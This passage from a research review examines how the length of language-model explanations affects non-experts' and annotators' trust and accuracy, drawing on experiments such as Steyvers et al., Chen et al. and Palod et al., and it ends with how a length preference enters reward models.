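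Together, the two conditions closely resemble the world in which writers lengthen everything without effort. With the report, the models wrote more than twice as much, whether they were right or wrong, and the average share of models answering a question correctly rose from 74% to 81%. A person who saw a mixture of answers from both conditions would therefore have a slight reason to prefer the long ones, but only because length would indicate which answers were written with the report. Once she knew which ones were, she would learn almost nothing more from length. Whether people still grow more confident in longer explanations is a separate question.

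The finding may not hold within each model, because it pools 34 models whose accuracy on the question alone ranged from 37% to 88%. If the more accurate models also tended to write less, pooling could hide a tendency for each model's longer answers to be right more often. The questions also had fixed options, so a longer answer could not be better by covering more of the topic, as a longer essay might be. Radiology questions may also differ from mathematics or programming questions, where the text a model writes before its answer can include the working.

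In the same data, Farajiamiri and colleagues found that agreement among the models was a much better sign of correctness than length. Without the report, the median share of models choosing the most common answer was 88% when that answer was right and 56% when it was wrong. Cliff's delta for this comparison was 0.82, about twenty times the figure for length. Agreement was still an imperfect sign, because on one question without the report and three with it, at least 80% of the models agreed on an answer and fewer than 40% were right. But a person who knows no radiology would have done far better to ask several models the same question and see how many agreed than to see which of them wrote the most.

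## How non-experts respond to longer explanations from language models

The length of the radiology answers barely predicted whether they were right. People may still become more confident in a longer explanation, and several recent experiments have tested this. Researchers show people a language model's answer with a rationale, meaning any explanation that supports the answer, and measure how much they believe the answer.

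### More words, more confidence

One of the most direct tests is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. The researchers recruited 301 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some people got multiple-choice exam questions on ten subjects, such as high school physics and world history, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

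The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from very low to very high. As a result, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the exam questions right, and GPT-4o got 63% of the trivia questions right, so a reader who believed every answer would often have been wrong.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in certainty and length. The researchers told the model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. For length, they gave no instruction, asked for as few words as possible, or removed the reasons and left only the statement of certainty. This gave nine versions. The table shows the median number of words.

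| Model | Long | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 | 9 |

No one saw the same question twice, and across the group each question appeared about equally often in every version. Long explanations were therefore no more likely than short ones to come with a right answer.

The long explanations did add substance. One question was what two carts have in common just after one hits the other and sticks to it, and the answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation included the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions (momentum is). The long one correctly used conservation of momentum, and also noted that the carts' different masses rule out some of the other options. A reader who knew some physics would have had good reason to prefer the long one.

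In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when given no reasons. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. It was 25 for long against short explanations and above 100 for short explanations against no reasons. With a factor of 25, someone who had thought a length effect as likely as not should now put its probability at about 96%. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size.

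The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was .54 for long explanations and .57 when the model gave no reasons. The Bayes factor for this comparison was .23, so the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. On this measure, long explanations appear to have raised people's confidence in wrong answers about as much as in right ones.

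### Whether these readers could check the answers

The people who got exam questions also chose an answer themselves after reading the model's. They would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer. With GPT-3.5 they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model, and with PaLM 2 they got 45% right, compared with 47%. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

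The participants knew something about the questions, but not enough to overrule a model that was wrong about half the time. When they disagreed with the model, it was wrong 61% of the time. Guessing among the other three options would have made them right about 20% of the time, but they were right 33% of the time. In the terms of the persuasion experiments, they were probably low-knowledge readers on most of the questions.

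The study by Steyvers and colleagues has no high-knowledge group to compare with the non-experts. The closest substitute is a survey at the end, in which participants estimated how many similar questions they would get right in each subject. The median estimates ranged from 30% to 45%. The researchers split participants at 50% in each subject and found no evidence that those who rated themselves higher were better at judging GPT-3.5's answers (an AUC of .600 compared with .579, with a Bayes factor below 1). The results for PaLM 2 were similar.

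This comparison doesn't show whether length sways people more when they know less, the question raised by the 1985 experiment. The researchers report how self-rated knowledge relates to judging the answers, but not how it relates to the effect of length. Others could check this in the published data, but the survey measures how informed people feel rather than how much they know.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that their participants processed the explanations shallowly and used simple cues such as length. That may be right, but the participants' ratings would look the same if they had read every word and used length because they couldn't judge the content. Prior knowledge may not reduce the effect of length much either. Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment on peer reviews by Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the information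 was the same, and people who read peer reviews are usually researchers themselves.

### A hiring task where extra reasons did little

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) got a different result in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They asked 752 people on Prolific to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants could look at ten past decisions to work out who tends to get hired. Participants decided whether to hire the candidate, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

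Every participant judged 20 candidates this way. For another 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating, so they had useful information to weigh against its advice.

One group saw no reasoning, only a loading symbol and the words "AI is thinking". Another saw extensive reasoning, which gave three reasons for the recommendation. A third saw brief reasoning, which gave only the first of those reasons. In the researchers' example, the extensive version has about 180 words and the brief one about 60. The table shows how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI, and how much their accuracy rose once they had the personality rating.

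| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When people had the personality rating, both brief and extensive reasoning made them agree with the AI more (p < .001), with no significant difference between the two. People who saw reasoning also made less use of information that they had and the AI lacked, and their accuracy rose significantly less than that of people who saw no reasoning.

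Brief reasoning also raised agreement with the AI more when people had private knowledge (4.0 points) than when they did not (1.3 points). We would expect the opposite if knowledge protected people from persuasion. The difference may be partly because people without the rating already agreed with the AI almost 89% of the time, which left few decisions to change. Knowing one extra fact about a candidate is also different from understanding a subject, since a participant might know that a candidate scored 5 for personality and still be unsure how much that should count.

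### Why the two studies might disagree

Chen and colleagues describe the lack of a length effect as surprising, given earlier research on persuasion, but their data don't rule out a modest effect. When people had no personality rating, the extra reasons raised agreement by 0.7 points. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the p values, was about 0.7 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 2.1 points. When people had the rating, the observed effect was 0.4 points, but an effect of almost 3 points would still fit the data.

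In both studies, giving some reasoning appears to have had a larger effect than adding more. In the hiring task, giving one reason instead of none raised agreement by 4.0 points, and two further reasons added only 0.4. In the question-answering experiment, the Bayes factor was larger for the step from no reasons to a short explanation than for the step from short to long. Because the same 179 people supplied both comparisons, the first step probably also had the larger effect relative to how much people's ratings varied. Yet the short explanations were only 15 to 25 words longer than the bare statement of certainty, and the long ones added another 40 to 81 words.

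Both sets of results would make sense if the first few dozen words persuade people a lot and later words persuade them less and less, because the two studies tested different ranges of length. The brief reasoning in the hiring task was about twice as long as the short explanations in the other study, and about as long as PaLM 2's long ones.

Maehigashi and Yamada offer some support for this in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*. They gave people Japanese explanations of an AI's advice about which route to take. Explanations of 100 and 300 characters increased trust and acceptance about as much as each other, compared with no explanation. A second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters, and people accepted the advice more after 300 or 1,000 characters than after 50. The table compares these results, counting two Japanese characters as roughly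 one English word.

| Study | Shorter text | Longer text | Did the longer text persuade more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 24 to 34 words | 64 to 115 words | Yes |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | About 25 words | About 150 words | Yes |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | About 50 words | About 150 words | No significant difference |
| Chen and colleagues | About 60 words | About 180 words | No significant difference |

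Length made a difference when the shorter text was under about 35 words but not when it was 50 or more. This pattern comes from four comparisons across three quite different tasks, so it could easily be a coincidence. A better test would use one task and perhaps six lengths, from ten words to a thousand.

If the pattern is real, it may depend more on the reasons an explanation gives than on its length. A 25-word explanation is often too short for a complete argument. Once readers have seen one complete reason for the answer, another hundred words may not add much.

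The extra reasons in the hiring task could also have worked against the recommendation. In the printed example, the AI rejects a candidate with little education and middling experience. Its first reason is that the company turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. Its second reason mentions that the company hired someone with that better education and even less experience, which makes the first reason look weaker. Participants could check these claims against the ten past decisions. Some may have been impressed by the number of reasons while others read them and noticed the problem, and the averages would not show either reaction.

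A ceiling on agreement is a less convincing explanation. People without the personality rating agreed with the AI about 90% of the time, which left little room for longer reasoning to increase agreement. But people with the rating who saw brief reasoning rejected the AI's advice 18.7% of the time, so agreement could have risen a few more points.

The measures also differ. A probability rating can show a small rise in confidence, but a hiring decision changes only if the rise is large enough. A person could therefore be more confident in the AI's advice after three reasons than after one and still make the same choice.

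People in the question-answering experiment also saw explanations of every length, so a long one stood out. Each person in the hiring task saw only one length, so someone who read 180 words of reasoning about every candidate had no short version to compare it with and may not have thought of it as long. This seems a plausible reason for a length rule to have less effect in the hiring task, and a researcher could test it by showing the same people both short and long explanations.

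The reasoning also appeared on the screen at 20 words per second, about five times as fast as most people read, so some participants may not have read the second and third reasons. That could explain why the content of those reasons had no effect, but not why the amount of text had no effect, because participants could see how much text there was without reading it.

### Other experiments on showing reasons

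In several other experiments, showing people an explanation also made them follow the model more. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which mainly uses general knowledge questions, varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

 

People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, similar to the effect in the hiring task. Explanations had about the same effect on following wrong advice (p = .387 for the difference), so there is no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

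In *Explaining Too Much?*, 559 people solved ten problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Some saw only a language model's answer, some saw its full reasoning first, and some saw a summary of the reasoning next to the answer. People who saw summaries trusted the model more than people who saw only answers, but did no better on the problems.

In *Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked factual claims with a model's help. Their trust changed with whether the model's rationale was correct and how certain it sounded, but how the interface presented the rationale made no significant difference. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), though, reports that when a chain of reasoning contains a mistake, people's trust depends mostly on whether they agree with the verdict.

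In *LLM4Trust* (2026), twenty volunteers estimated how much one member of an online community trusted another, a task that was new to them. They were more accurate and more confident when they had a model's explanation. The researchers hid the model's final answer, so the volunteers had to follow the reasoning to benefit from it. But they answered each question twice, once with an explanation and once without, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

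To study length directly, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals whether GPT-5's answers to 15 critical thinking questions were correct. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error in the conclusion without changing the reasoning. The explanations had between 42 and 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated probability that a person judged the answer correctly, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

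| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 25% (13 to 42) | 54% (36 to 71) | 31% (17 to 49) |
| Model right | 72% (53 to 85) | 81% (72 to 88) | 80% (54 to 93) |

People caught wrong answers most often when the explanation was of medium length, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that this may be a "sweet spot". The evidence for that is weak, because there were only two or three wrong answers per length and each question came with an explanation of only one length. The medium-length explanations may just have had the errors that were easiest to spot. If longer text simply made people more trusting, they should have caught the fewest errors in the long explanations, but they caught the fewest in the short ones.

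### False trust, and explanations that argue both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of explanation that people now see from language models. They gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

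The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued in up to 250 words that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it.

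Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%. The last column of the table shows the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted.

| What people saw | False trust | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
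|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. The table doesn't support that very well. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The researchers reasonably suggest that these people didn't know enough to judge a bare answer, but this still means that every kind of explanation reduced false trust. The full trace made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and by the measure in the last column it was as useful as the two-sided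 explanation.

The one-sided explanation comes closest to the pattern in the abstract. People who saw it accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (58.0% compared with 54.2%), but the increase was larger for right answers.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, or more if one person's judgments tend to be alike. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points compared with the answer alone, a difference chance could easily produce. Acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points after a full trace, which is less likely to be due to chance.

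Two-sided explanations are still interesting as a remedy because readers who know little about a topic, unlike knowledgeable ones, have to get objections from somewhere else. They are also evidence against a simple rule that more text is more convincing. People accepted fewer answers after reading two-sided explanations than after reading one-sided ones (57.3% compared with 66.0%), even though the two-sided explanations could be twice as long.

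The objections may not have been very informative, though. In the example the researchers print, DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer is that someone might have mishandled a substitution or got a sign wrong. It doesn't claim that either mistake happened, and much the same objections would fit a wrong answer. Objections like these could make readers warier of right and wrong answers alike. Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided one reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, so some of the gain may come from general caution. A fairer test would compare it with a plain warning that the model is wrong half the time.

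Before seeing each answer, people in the study also said whether they knew the solution. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer only and 58.9% with the full trace. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, it was 80.0% with the answer only and 63.6% with the trace. Explanations may therefore help people who know little and distract those who know more, but the second group was very small. For example, the 61.5% accuracy for people who knew the answer and saw a two-sided explanation would match 8 correct judgments out of 13.

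Steyvers and colleagues tested another remedy, making the model's stated certainty match its actual confidence. They simulated this by keeping only the cases where the two happened to match. The AUC of people's ratings rose from about .59 to .60 with the default explanations to between .65 and .69. The researchers chose the cut-offs for high and low confidence using the same data, which probably inflates the result a little, but other cut-offs gave broadly similar results. People became better at recognising doubtful answers but not at answering the exam questions themselves, since they didn't know what to put instead.

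### Which findings may outlast the models

The 2025 study tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are old, and newer models would get more of these questions right. Readers would then be less overconfident even if they trusted the answers just as much, because more of the answers would be correct. The size of the overconfidence in the study therefore depends on the models and questions as much as on the readers.

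The finding that longer explanations raise confidence is more likely to last, because it concerns how people react to text and fits older persuasion experiments, in which the text came from an invented speaker. Showing any reasons at all has also had an effect with newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro in the hiring task. But people who have used these models for years may have learned that they write at length whether or not they are right, and may stop being impressed by length.

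Long explanations may not remain useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the 2025 study, the model chose an answer before writing an explanation for it, so a wrong answer came with an argument in its favour. A trace that a model writes while working out its answer may contain more that a reader can use, such as a visible calculation error. The results with DeepSeek R1's traces suggest this, though 25 people per group is too few to be sure.

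## From readers of a message to annotators of a chain of thought

The people in those experiments were deciding how far to believe an answer. An annotator reads the same kind of text as a job. She marks whether a model's output is good, or which of two outputs is better, and the developer may use her choices for training. If the Milwaukee students are any guide to annotators, we can predict how she will treat a long chain of thought:

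1. Annotators often lack the knowledge to check a model's reasoning.
2. Judges who lack that knowledge lean on length.
3. A long rationale is no surer sign of a right answer than a short one.
4. So annotators' approval favours long rationales, whether the answers are right or wrong.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence, because the 1985 experiment did not study annotators and gave only weak evidence that readers' prior knowledge changes the effect of message length.

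### Whether annotators can check the reasoning

Following a solution is usually easier than finding one, so an annotator may be able to check a chain of thought that she couldn't have written. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people from a university mailing list long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. When people had only the raw text, they correctly judged whether the model's answer was right in 17 of 18 cases. But the problems were a sum about selling clips, a question about the years between two events, and a logic puzzle about four houses. Developers can check answers to such problems against a key, so they need annotators most where the problems are harder or have no key.

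Readers also don't always check claims they know enough to check. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, chose 40 general questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write correct and flawed answers. One flawed answer recommended "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga, and ten cups of coffee a day, which most adults know is too much. Crowd workers who rated the answers for accuracy scored short answers with several major errors about as high as short correct ones (955 compared with 963).

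It is therefore safer to claim only that annotators often don't check, whatever the reason. The reason still matters to a developer, because hiring specialists helps only if the annotators lack knowledge, and allowing more time helps only if they lack time.

### Whether knowledge reduces the pull of length

The argument requires only that non-experts rely on length, so it can hold even if experts do too. But if experts rely on it just as much, prior knowledge isn't the explanation. Testing this would require experts and laypeople to judge the same model outputs at different lengths. Such comparisons are scarce, and none in medicine, law or programming seems to settle the question; Wu and Aji come closest.

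GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each question. Some were correct, some had factual errors, and some were in imperfect English, and each kind came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. On Mechanical Turk, 377 American crowd workers compared 5,280 pairs of answers. Twenty people with at least a master's degree judged 200 of the same pairs. Wu and Aji called these graders experts, but their degrees were not tied to the topics, so "graduates" is more accurate.

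The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings implies how often the higher-rated answer should win, with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows the win rates these ratings imply when a correct answer is compared with one that has several major errors.

| Correct answer | Flawed answer | Correct answer wins, crowd | Correct answer wins, graduates |
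|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| 50 words | 50 words | 55% | 76% |
| 100 words | 50 words | 71% | 87% |
| 50 words | 100 words | 42% | 69% |

The crowd workers, unlike the graduates, preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one. Changing which answer was longer shifted the correct answer's chances of being preferred by 29 points among crowd workers and 18 among graduates, so length biased the graduates less.

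The graduates seem to have liked length at least as much as the crowd workers did. In these comparisons, going from 50 to 100 words multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.8 for crowd workers and 1.7 for graduates. Across all six kinds of answer, the figures are about 1.7 and 2.4. But the graduates were much better at noticing errors, so errors usually decided their choices. We would expect this pattern if everyone uses the same rule and some people have better evidence to consider alongside it.

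The graduates' ratings rest on only about 33 comparisons per version, so their larger figure may be due to chance. Wu and Aji also counted how often each group chose the longer answer, and by that measure the graduates showed the least bias. Some preference for length is reasonable, because both groups judged overall quality and a 100-word answer about stress can offer twice as much advice as a short one. But when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, graduates still rated long error-free answers above short error-free ones (1180 compared with 1040).

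Specialists' preferences don't provide a clear standard either. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts in several fields chose between answers written by people and answers by GPT-3, an older model. They preferred the model's answers about 62% of the time overall and 90% of the time in economics and law, but in history they preferred the human answers 76% of the time. The human answers in history were the longest in the study, averaging 356 words, but the history questions were also the most complex. Experts in the same field often disagreed, and the researchers attributed this to differences in how people weigh the qualities of a long answer. The study had no lay group, so it can't show whether expertise changed the effect of length.

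Education alone doesn't remove the attraction of a long answer. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three academics rate answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to reward dense answers and long lists of references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. One faulted an answer as "too brief" when the researchers thought it clear and complete. When Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter did not exist but then listed changes to it, none of the three objected.

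The three participants were researchers in communication technology, and they had little special knowledge of the questions they judged, which covered bus refunds, health services and invented events. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study shows that educated readers can be misled this way, but not how often.

### Whether longer rationales are more often right

Readers had almost no reason to trust length in the radiology answers, but a chain of thought might be different. Developers build models that reason at length because long reasoning helps the models with hard problems, so perhaps an annotator should expect a better answer after a long chain.

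That reasoning applies when comparing a model that thinks at length with one that doesn't. But an annotator usually compares two outputs for the same question, often from the same model. *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests language models as judges, contains 350 such pairs, each with one right answer and one wrong answer. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561.

Longer reasoning traces may even be less accurate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared the traces of ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. Among traces for the same question, the shorter ones had higher accuracy, and so did those with a smaller share of text spent reviewing earlier steps. Removing a failed attempt from a trace that had gone wrong raised accuracy substantially. A plausible explanation is that a model writes more when it has difficulty with a problem. If so,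 annotators who take length as a sign of thoroughness would favor the traces in which the model had the most difficulty.

### What a lean towards length does to approval

If length is unrelated to correctness, a preference for longer answers does little harm, at least to the share of pairs that the correct answer wins, because it helps the correct answer as often as it hurts. In the crowd workers' ratings, the correct answer wins 71% of pairs when it is the longer one and 42% when it is the shorter one. If each case makes up half of all pairs, the correct answer wins about 57% overall, roughly the same as when the two answers are equally long.

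Annotators choose the longer answer 71% of the time when it is right and 58% of the time when it is wrong, or about 64% overall. Adding more annotators wouldn't fix this, because they would also favour longer answers. A developer who checked only how often annotators picked the right answer would see nothing unusual, but would still be training on choices that favour long answers.

If longer traces are more often wrong, the lean toward longer answers also lowers accuracy. For example, if the longer answer were right in only 40% of pairs, the crowd workers would pick the right answer about 54% of the time.

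### How an annotator's job differs from a student's

The Milwaukee students read an opinion and gave their own. Annotators work under different conditions, some of which should weaken the effect of length and others strengthen it.

- Developers ask annotators whether an output is correct. This should direct attention to the reasoning and away from length. It doesn't do so completely, since the crowd workers who judged accuracy alone still rated long error-free answers above short ones (1056 compared with 963).
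- Annotators work for pay. If the pay depends on being right, they have a stake in the answer, and in the persuasion experiments a stake usually made people examine arguments more closely. If it depends on how many items they finish, they have a reason to hurry, and length is something a hurried reader can see at a glance.
- Annotators often see two outputs side by side, which makes a difference in length obvious. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual model outputs, people comparing two answers slightly favoured the longer one. The preference grew with the difference in length and then shrank once it passed 100 words, possibly because very long answers contained gibberish. But two outputs that disagree also show an annotator where to look, which should help her judge the content.
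- Annotators may be able to look things up, which partly makes up for missing knowledge and should weaken the effect of length. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more. Many chose the weaker answer because it was clearer, more detailed or more practical, and only 84 of 300 judgments favoured the better one. After the researchers added truthful notes, for example that an answer had no traceable source, 165 did. The notes came free, though, while looking things up takes time.
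- Annotators usually have no prior opinion about the answer. A judge who starts at even odds is the one whom any cue moves most, so this should strengthen the effect of length. On the other hand, she has no view to defend.

Readers who have a view find errors selectively. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 crowd workers read a model's reasoning about a moral question and said whether it contained an error. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 55% noticed if the model's verdict agreed with the benchmark's label, and 82% noticed if it disagreed. When the reasoning was sound, 4% reported an error if the verdict agreed with the label, and 27% did if it disagreed. An annotator checking a physics solution is less likely to have this problem, so annotators may be better judges than the persuasion experiments suggest, at least on questions people have no feelings about.

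How closely annotators resemble the students in Milwaukee depends on these conditions. An annotator with sources, an hour and a bonus for accuracy is in a very different position from the students, while one who compares two answers every minute is in a similar position, or possibly a worse one.

### The cost of checking

Length can also mislead a judge who isn't impressed by it, because a judge with a fixed amount of time can check a smaller share of a long chain than of a short one.

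Suppose a chain of thought contains one false step, and a judge has time to check ten steps, which she picks at random. When she checks the false step, she recognises it 80% of the time if she is an expert and 30% of the time if she isn't. In a 10-step chain she checks every step, so these are also her chances of catching the error. In a 40-step chain she has only a one in four chance of checking the false step, so her chances of catching it fall to 20% if she is an expert and 7.5% if she isn't.

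Suppose half of all chains are sound, the other half have one false step each, and an annotator approves every chain in which she finds no fault. An expert who reads 100 chains of 10 steps approves the 50 sound ones and 10 of the flawed ones, so 83% of the chains she approves are sound.

| Judge | Steps in the chain | Catches the false step | Approved chains that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 80% | 83% |
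| Expert | 40 | 20% | 56% |
| Non-expert | 10 | 30% | 59% |
| Non-expert | 40 | 7.5% | 52% |

In this example, an expert reading the long chain does worse than a non-expert reading the short one, so length hurts experts too, though through a different mechanism from the length heuristic. The expert loses more points than the non-expert (60 versus 22.5), but both lose three quarters of what they could catch.

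The two effects also produce different patterns of approval. A judge who takes length as a sign of support will approve long chains more often whether they are right or wrong, while one who runs out of time will approve them more often only when they are wrong. A researcher could therefore separate the effects by looking only at right answers, where missed errors can't explain a preference for longer chains. The results of Steyvers and colleagues fit the heuristic better, but even their long explanations typically had no more than about 115 words and took little time to read.

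Real chains of thought can be far longer than 40 steps. Felder and colleagues cite a measurement of one small reasoning model that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens per mathematics question. That is perhaps 11,000 words, which would take three quarters of an hour to read without checking any of it.

The calculation's assumptions could overstate or understate how hard it is to judge a long chain. Judges don't pick steps at random, and an expert may know which steps tend to go wrong. If that doubled her chance of checking the false step, she would catch it 40% of the time in the long chain instead of 20%. A false step early on may also produce an absurd result later, which gives her several chances to notice it. And if the 40 steps are simply the original ten cut into smaller pieces, each one is quicker to check. But a chain with more steps is also more likely to contain a mistake.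 If each step has a 2% chance of being false, a 10-step chain has an 18% chance of containing at least one error and a 40-step chain a 55% chance.

The most important assumption is that the annotator approves any chain of thought she can't fault. A stricter annotator would approve only chains she had finished checking, so the extra effort of checking long chains would count against them. Which approach an annotator takes probably depends on her instructions and on whether the form lets her answer "I don't know."

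### Looking for errors in a model's reasoning

Several studies have put errors into model reasoning and asked people to find them. *Critical or Compliant?* altered one step in sound chains by leaving it out, making the chain contradict itself, or adding a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description of the scene. Each participant saw one chain. The table shows how many reported an error and their average trust in the model on a 7-point scale.

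| Chain | Reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice, and readers trusted chains with a missing step more than the other flawed chains. If readers simply preferred length, they should have trusted these chains less, because removing a step makes a chain shorter. They trusted chains with an invented detail least, even though these were as long as the originals or longer. This is limited evidence against a simple preference for length, because a single sentence is a small change in length and nobody saw two versions to compare.

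A missing step is hard to see because nothing on the page is wrong. The reader has to know what should have been there, so prior knowledge ought to help most with this kind of error, though the researchers didn't measure expertise. Missing steps also seem to be common. They were the most frequent fault when the researchers examined unaltered reasoning from six models.

Tone mattered even when length barely varied. The researchers wrote the chains in hedged, neutral and confident versions that differed by only 1.5 tokens on average. Participants noticed 50.4% of the errors in hedged chains, compared with 40.5% in confident ones. Longer explanations often sound more confident, so some of the apparent effect of length in other experiments may come from tone.

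The formats people prefer may not be the ones that best help them find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) showed 50 participants GPT-5's solutions in six formats, including a bare answer, a plain step-by-step chain, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. Some solutions contained one planted wrong calculation or false premise. Participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but the plain chains helped them more in finding and locating errors. With the formats they preferred, participants also reported errors in sound solutions more often, and they trusted the solutions but were not very willing to verify them.

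The solutions had fewer than four steps on average, so nobody ran out of time to check them. Visible structure seems to have increased approval without making checking easier, as length does in the argument about annotators. Annotators who reward the format they like may be rewarding one that makes their own work harder.

Long traces can also make readers suspicious. In the ReTrace study, some participants said they grew more doubtful after seeing the model hesitate and check itself repeatedly. Most of the others said that understanding how the model reached its answer made them more confident. Rechecking made up 65% and 88% of the steps in two of the three traces, so a reader could take their length as a sign of diligence or of trouble. The second reading fits the finding that wrong traces tend to be longer and contain more reviewing.

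Readers of the raw traces also misjudged how much of the text was rechecking, by a median of 14.6 percentage points. One participant said that valuable information gets lost "because I just give up on reading it". Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), another study of readers diagnosing reasoning errors, similarly found the chains too long and repetitive to keep in mind, and the self-corrections made it hard for them to connect conclusions with premises. Some examined the plan, some the key assumptions and some the repeated passages. They checked steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew, and one asked for a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

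## How annotators' preference for length enters a trained model

When an annotator approves a long rationale that she couldn't check, the mistake affects one comparison. But developers train on many thousands of comparisons, and if annotators share a liking for length, the trained model can pick it up as a habit. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
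2. An annotator picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model to give the picked answer a higher score than the other one.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

The reward model is trained on annotators' choices without their reasons. If annotators choose long answers partly because they are long, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will predict those choices better than one that doesn't.

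### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for comparing two items at a time. Each answer has a score, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time when it is one point ahead and 88% of the time when it is two points ahead.

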